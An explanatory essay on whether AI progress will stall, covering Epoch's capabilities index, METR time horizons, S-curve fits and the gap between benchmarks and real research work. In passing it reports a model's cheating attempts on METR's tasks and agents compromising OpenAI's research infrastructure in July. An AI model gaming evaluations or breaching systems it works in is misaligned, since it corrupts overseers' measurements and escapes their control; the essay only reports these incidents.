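# Will AI progress stall? Forecasting capability trends and the spread of existing capabilities

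## What a stall and the diffusion of AI capability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The most capable of these systems have improved quickly in programming, mathematics and other fields, and forecasters disagree about how long that will continue. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or flatten out, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A second question is how soon other developers can match the capabilities that the leading developers' systems already have.

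### The frontier and its inputs

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at the frontier. Their strongest released models (trained networks) are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Companies also keep models to themselves, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can lie below the true one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. METR's evidence included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

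Progress at the frontier depends on several inputs. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Data are the texts, images and practice problems from which the model learns. Algorithms are the training methods, and algorithmic progress means improving them so that the same performance takes less compute. Developers can also let a trained model compute for longer when it answers, so that it works through intermediate steps first. Models built to do this, called reasoning models, appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* lists human labour and coding agents as inputs alongside compute and data. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on their own, so their use makes AI an input to its own improvement, an effect known as research feedback.

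One input to AI progress can partly substitute for another. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25%. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, these gains came largely without larger training runs. A shortage of one input is therefore weak evidence of a stall without evidence that the other inputs cannot make up for it.

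### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. To address this, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. If one model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is harder, and the index can use that difference to rank a later model tested only on the new one against models tested only on the old one.

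Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates these values for all models and benchmarks together from the scores, without using release dates or compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

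WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4), so comparing them shows the effect of the slope. The first three rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two come from applying its formula to higher capabilities.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
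| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

The index has no maximum, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the intervals depend on modelling assumptions. This is a strong objection to claims about how much ability a model gained in absolute terms. It is a weaker objection to comparisons of how fast the index rose in different years, though the result of such a comparison holds only for this index and might differ on another scale.

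Anthropic keeps its own version of ECI, called AECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. hugobowne points out in *Epoch AI* that few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

### The time horizon

METR's scale uses a more tangible unit, human working time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50%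 chance of success.

In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as METR's original, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, which gives a horizon of t = 2^(a/b). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66.

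A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 12-hour figure is also specific to software work. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

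The human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid set of timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that a tenfold increase in task length is much easier for AI from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The broad picture has held up better than the individual figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and measured 14 models again, the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals.

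Charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, for example from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is H₀ · 2^(m/d), and its base-2 logarithm is log₂(H₀) + m/d. This is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a straight line on such a chart means exponential growth. With a doubling every seven months, the original paper's estimate for the years since 2019, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. ECI can be plotted without taking a logarithm. When Epoch launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady climb in ECI went with exponential growth in task length.

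### Slowdown, stall and acceleration

The rate of progress is the frontier's gain per year on a stated scale, measured in points for ECI and in doublings for the time horizon. A slowdown is a lasting fall in that rate, and an acceleration is a lasting rise. A stall is a slowdown so deep that the frontier hardly moves for a year or more, so that the best model one December has about the same time horizon as the best model the December before. If the doubling time of the horizon lengthened from 7 months to 14, yearly growth would drop from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold, which is a slowdown but far from a stall.

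Forecasters have to state the scale they use because it can determine whether progress appears to slow or accelerate. Suppose a time horizon grows from 4 hours to 16 in one year and from 16 to 32 in the next. Growth slows from two doublings to one, but it appears to accelerate when measured in hours, because the yearly gain rises from 12 to 16.

The word "lasting" also matters because progress becomes visible in jumps, when a company releases a model, and a few quiet months between releases are not a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracks the public frontier using models that beat every earlier release when they came out. It repeats the analysis with values filled in between those release dates, because more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress.

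Benchmark scores can level off even when AI progress has not stalled. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Scores flatten near the top even on a test without errors. In the ARC-AGI column above, ten more ECI points raise a model's score from 72% to 96%, but the next ten raise it only to 99%.

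Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon becomes erratic instead of flat, because the model fails too few tasks to set an upper bound. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

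When a company holds back a finished model, public models can appear to stall while AI capability continues to advance. The choice of which models to count can therefore change the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that one could still describe Anthropic's recent record as a single step up followed by the old pace if counting only public models, but not if internal models are included. If public releases show no progress for a year, outsiders cannot tell from the releases alone whether developers stopped making progress or withheld their better models.

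A year in which models get cheaper but no stronger is harder to classify. Suppose developers cut the price of last year's best performance to a tenth but never exceed that performance. Algorithmic progress has continued, and many more people can afford the result, yet the frontier as defined here has stalled. In practice, lower prices and stronger performance are hard to separate, because a buyer can spend the savings on longer computation per answer, which often raises scores. Anyone who claims a stall should therefore say how much computation the tested models could use.

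Developers may also choose to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown by all frontier laboratories. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed with it. If every leading developer stopped for a year, the frontier would stall by the definition above, which applies whatever the cause. Such a stall would not be evidence that the methods had reached their limit, and it could end as soon as one developer resumed. If a single company paused, the frontier would stall only if no rival moved past it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", according to an update quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. A deliberate pause that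 delayed this past 2027 would therefore leave the forecast untested.

### Diffusion and adoption

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that reached it first to other developers. Adoption is its uptake by the people and organisations that use AI. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. This included more than half the population in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure adoption, and they would be the same if one company served all 700 million people and no other developer could build anything comparable.

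Conversely, a laboratory may match last year's frontier but attract hardly any users. The distinction matters for control because a company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot take the copies back.

Two quantities describe how far a follower is behind the frontier. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level and the follower reaching it. The performance gap is the difference between their scores on the same day. If the frontier gains 10 ECI points a year and a follower trails it by one year, the gap is 10 points. If the frontier then stops while the follower keeps its pace, the gap closes within a year. The questions of a stall and of diffusion belong together because frontier progress determines which capabilities exist,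 while diffusion determines who has them and when. If progress stalled in 2027, the capabilities of 2026 would still spread to developers who lack them now.

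## Whether benchmark trends show a slowdown or an acceleration

### The reports of a wall in late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading AI companies were gaining less from their main method of improvement, training larger models on more data with more compute. The companies had relied on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between those inputs and how well a model predicts text. According to Time, The Information described doubts inside OpenAI after an unreleased model, Orion, fell short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at leading companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong supporter of scaling, said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, an author who had warned since 2022 that progress would stall, said, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

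The companies disputed the slowdown. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of deviations from the scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". Most of these people had a stake in the answer. A slowdown could have frightened the large companies' investors, and it would have suited Sutskever, whose new company had less money and compute than its rivals. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought a lull was normal at that stage. GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute, and only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase in compute would need up to a million specialised processors, more than any known cluster had.

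In November 2026 OpenAI released perplexity figures for its models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Models learn to make these predictions in pretraining, the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and from the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, so the lack of change may reflect OpenAI's choice of model sizes as well as weak returns from pretraining. The figures are also uncertain, because OpenAI measured them on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models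 split text into units.

Frontier models kept improving in the meantime. By Lee's figures, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose ninefold in a year, from 40 minutes for the reasoning model o1 in December 2024 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The sceptics had a point about pretraining, but its plateau did not stall overall progress because another method took over. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus now describes the wall as a claim about pure scaling and credits much of the recent gain to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. This narrower claim fits the later record better, but it gives no reason to expect a stall while other methods are available. By thezvi's reading of the figures, OpenAI's pretraining has also been improving again since GPT-5.3.

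### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. It used four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, which means constant progress. Two others are also made of straight lines. One fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other lets the slope change once, at whatever date fits best. The remaining five bend upwards. From slowest to fastest growth, they are a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. When the metric is the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the time horizon itself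 grows exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with the scores of later models. It then repeated this, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out. The main measure, which Epoch chose in advance, was the typical size of the forecast error over the following six months.

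On three of the metrics, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast. This result held for four different ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML, however, a single straight line with no acceleration did best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, unusual conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of slope reliably.

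Epoch does not attribute the acceleration to reasoning alone. In the same few months, developers let models compute for longer when answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. All three accelerating metrics rely heavily on those fields, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

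The study is weaker evidence about the future than about the past. It shows that progress was faster after 2024 than before. But several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate, and the curves diverge widely when extended by a few years. The comparison also could not have detected an approaching plateau, because none of the eight curves levels off.

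### METR's doubling times

METR's figures show the same change in more familiar units. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for the 50% horizon on both the original and enlarged suites, with 95% confidence intervals for some.

| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
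| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the full-period figure for the new suite relies on their old scores. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, it grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, compared with about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Part of the speed-up in the right-hand column comes from the change of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. But the old suite also shows shorter doubling times in recent years, so the new tasks affect how large the acceleration is more than whether there is one. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated a more moderate speed-up the previous August, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

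The timing of long tasks is a more serious weakness. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the horizons of recent models but hardly change those of older models, because only recent models can do many of these tasks. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR, accepts a colleague's point that such an error could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

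The horizons of the newest models are even less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new suite, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, slightly more than double. Taken alone, the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is compatible with anything from no progress since Opus 4.5 to a doubling every three weeks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

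The result still surprised forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a median forecast already above the long-run trend. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks. This was not the version Anthropic announced on 7 April. abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had used Anthropic's internal index to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours for the April version, well beyond what METR's tasks could measure. The early version's score therefore neither confirms nor refutes that prediction.

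Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates put the model close to the existing trend on the public ECI, but they were converted from Anthropic's own scores and did not come from separate tests. At the time, Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run. Todd also considered whether general skills were carrying over to ever longer tasks, and whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The case for a lasting acceleration is now stronger. METR's investigators at Anthropic later estimated that the company had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had before, and OpenAI's internal success rates on research tasks have also risen.

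According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues reported in their November 2026 update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The evidence for continued exponential improvement is therefore strongest on tasks where success is easy to check, a limit that Epoch also noted in April.

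### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the most detailed statistical case for a coming plateau. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argue that an S-curve describes METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They aim to show that a plateau is plausible, and they accept that continued exponential growth is too.

They took 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

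h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, t is the release date, γ is the curve's ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and position. The curve steepens until its midpoint, or inflection, and then flattens. Ge and colleagues estimated from their fit that the midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR's original paper had placed it far in the future.

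A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so doubling its value there gives the ceiling. On METR's old suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the midpoint, 6 June, so the implied ceiling is about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

Later models soon passed that level. In December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, though its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours on the new suite. The new tasks tend to give higher scores, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's score rose, brings it to only 5.3 hours, the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which counted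 cheating as failure, was 11.3 hours.

A curve that failed so soon could still fit its data well because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, early models hardly affect the fit. To climb from half its ceiling in June 2025 to the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the S-curve must be so steep that its early part doubles about every 70 to 80 days. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly ten seconds or less, whereas METR measured about five minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of 30 or more, which would be a very large error on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes the error is only about five, no more than the curve's typical error across all the models.

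A single S-curve also fits the whole period since 2019 poorly, because a logistic curve's doubling time can only lengthen and METR's doubling times have shortened since 2023.

Ge and colleagues have a second model that avoids this problem. It treats a model's horizon as base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve, so overall growth can speed up when reasoning arrives even though base ability is levelling off. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. From then on, reasoning could add less than one doubling, and base ability, already well past its midpoint, would add little. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and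 then flattens.

This model had a smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 204 against 340. Ge and colleagues do not treat that as rigorous evidence that their model is better, since it has more parameters, the two fits have different targets, and they tested neither on unseen data. Their stronger contribution is a proof that a product of several S-curves, with midpoints spaced out in time, can grow roughly exponentially for a long period, slow as each component matures, and flatten after the last one. An exponential trend may therefore depend on a supply of new methods, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that the supply will last.

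Past data are evidence for that assumption but cannot guarantee it. Reasoning models arrived just as pretraining gains had become small at OpenAI, and the trend sped up. The exponential trend METR reported in November 2026 is also evidence against a plateau starting in July, although a few months of noisy measurements cannot rule out the start of one.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart because a logistic S-curve begins as an exponential. If both have the same early growth, the S-curve's height n doublings before its midpoint is 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ) of the exponential's. Three doublings before the midpoint, this fraction is 8/9, so the S-curve is only 11% lower. In the table below, the S-curve's ceiling is 100 and each step is one doubling of the exponential. The last column applies to a horizon that at first doubles every 89 days.

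| Position | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve lower by | Doubling time of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings before midpoint | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% | 100 days |
| 2 before | 25 | 20 | 20% | 111 days |
| 1 before | 50 | 33 | 33% | 134 days |
| Midpoint | 100 | 50 | 50% | 178 days |
| 1 after | 200 | 67 | 67% | 267 days |
| 2 after | 400 | 80 | 80% | 445 days |

METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. The S-curve does not fall a factor of two below the exponential until its midpoint, so a single measurement would give little warning of a slowdown. At the recent pace, three doublings take under nine months, so a trend could still look exponential on METR's chart when it is less than a year from the point where growth starts to level off.

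The same ambiguity makes estimated ceilings unstable. METR rejects logistic fits because, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, Opus 4.5, one additional model from the same suite, scored 40% above the ceiling fitted by Ge and colleagues. Progress could still level off at a higher ceiling. But a sceptic who fits a new S-curve with a later midpoint after each release, without committing to a date, has made no testable forecast.

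Better measurements of long tasks would help most in showing whether progress is slowing or accelerating. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The suite would also have to stay the same for a year or more, since changing the tasks can change the slope of the trend. If the doubling time on a stable suite lengthened from about 90 days to 130 and then 180 over several model releases, that would be strong evidence of an approaching plateau.

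The 80% horizon stays within the range of existing tasks for longer than the 50% horizon. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was on trend or slightly below it at 80%, but somewhat above trend at 50%. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR fits a two-parameter curve to each model's results. Better performance on the hardest tasks flattens that curve, which can lower the 80% figure even when the model has not become less reliable.

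Forecasters could also include curves that level off in a test like Epoch's and score them on models released after the fit. The results would count against the single S-curve of Ge and colleagues, which levels off at three and a half hours. Forecasters could score Ge and colleagues' two-part model on releases since July 2026.

Measuring the components separately would show whether gains from one method are shrinking while another sustains the overall trend. OpenAI's perplexity figures, an early example of such measurements, are consistent with Ge and colleagues' conclusion that base ability had nearly levelled off by 2025. But the improvement since GPT-5.3 does not fit a single S-curve with a midpoint in November 2024.

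## Whether gains on benchmarks carry over to real work

A sceptic can accept the upward trends in ECI and the time horizon and still doubt that AI is improving as quickly at real work. Benchmark scores could rise faster than usefulness because benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can grade, and developers favour the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Real work is often messier. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change during a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well.

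In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no guide to AI's wider effects. He cites differences between test tasks and real ones that METR itself has acknowledged. A computer can score every METR task, none involves working or competing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes.

Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability, which matters more at work than in a test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%.

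These are reasons to expect a gap between performance on benchmarks and in real work, but they do not show how large the gap is or whether it is growing. Until September 2026, there was little data from real work to settle either question.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

That month OpenAI published figures on how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, and OpenAI left out attempts with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

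In November OpenAI published an update with success rates for work that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied by activity. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those in launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest of these rates, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models. Programmers can test such code automatically, so tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for agents. Some activities may involve shorter tasks, which would raise their success rates.

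Google DeepMind released a similar chart of success by task length with its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but it covers only one period, so it cannot show growth. But according to a Russian news article on that report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

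### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In November, the writer Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then converted ECI scores into time horizons, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. This gave horizons of roughly 6 hours, 41 times the Google DeepMind figure, and 9 hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

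The 16-minute estimate already includes an adjustment in AI's favour. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. If 10% of tasks are impossible for these reasons, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised the estimate to allow for this and found that the conclusions barely changed.

Naam's second finding, which matters more for forecasts, is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than in either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend, so it was falling further behind both.

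OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. One can draw METR's type of curve through each month's two rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups.

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation assumes that no tasks are impossible. If 10% were impossible, the October figure would rise to 26 minutes, a change of less than one doubling.

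The slow growth that Naam reports appears to depend heavily on the 80% threshold. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled in about five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for the years since 2023. OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar. By the five-point rule, the horizon should then have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. Growth on real work therefore lagged behind what the benchmarks predicted at both success rates, but by much less at 50%.

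One possible explanation is that some failures have little to do with a task's length. A vague request or a broken tool can make an agent fail at a ten-minute job, and a stronger model may not help. Such failures limit the 80% horizon even as agents get better at long tasks. The 80% figure is still more relevant for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Experts' time and strangers' time

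Part of the difference in level comes from whose working time each measure uses. METR explains that its time horizon is closer to what a newcomer, such as a new hire or a remote contractor, can accomplish than to what an experienced employee can. Suppose a bug would take a new contractor five hours to fix but would take the programmer who wrote the code 30 minutes. If an agent fixed it, METR would credit the agent with a five-hour task, while a company that estimates its own staff's time would credit it with a 30-minute one.

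Naam acknowledges this difference and cites an estimate that it could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold correction would shrink the 33-fold gap to 3.3 and the 41-fold gap to 4.1. The correction is probably no larger than this, because OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the time "a human" would take, and that person may not be an expert in the code concerned. The difference could explain slower growth if the ratio of strangers' time to experts' time rises with task length, but not if the ratio is constant.

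### Changes in what researchers delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose new ones each month. As models improve, researchers may give them harder work, which can lower the success rate. In the invented example below, every task would take a person two to four hours, but some are routine and others open-ended.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 70% |
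| Success on open-ended tasks | 20% | 35% |
| Share of tasks that are open-ended | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success | 52% | 49% |

The agent improves on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate drops by three points. Grouping tasks by length does not prevent this, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before, which is consistent with such a shift. But selection can also raise the measured success rate, if researchers learn which jobs agents handle well and stop giving them the others. In the example, dropping all open-ended tasks would lift June's success rate from 52% to 60% with no change in the agent. OpenAI warned in November that part of the measured improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que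 sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The selection effect therefore weakens Naam's evidence of slow growth but doesn't show that true growth was faster.

OpenAI also tightened security in the middle of Naam's June-to-October period. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it restricted its training environments, and in August it confined its Astra model to more secure ones. The restrictions may have made some tasks harder.

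OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by testing each new model on a fixed sample of real tasks from one month, with the same tools and the same rules for judging success.

### Tests on messier tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated its tasks by how many features of messy real work they had, and found similar doubling trends on the messier and cleaner ones. Witkin stresses that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Together, these results suggest that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement. But the newest models in the paper date from early 2025, and a computer could score even the messier tasks.

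Automatic scoring can miss problems. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality. METR cautioned that the sample was too small for the exact numbers to mean much.

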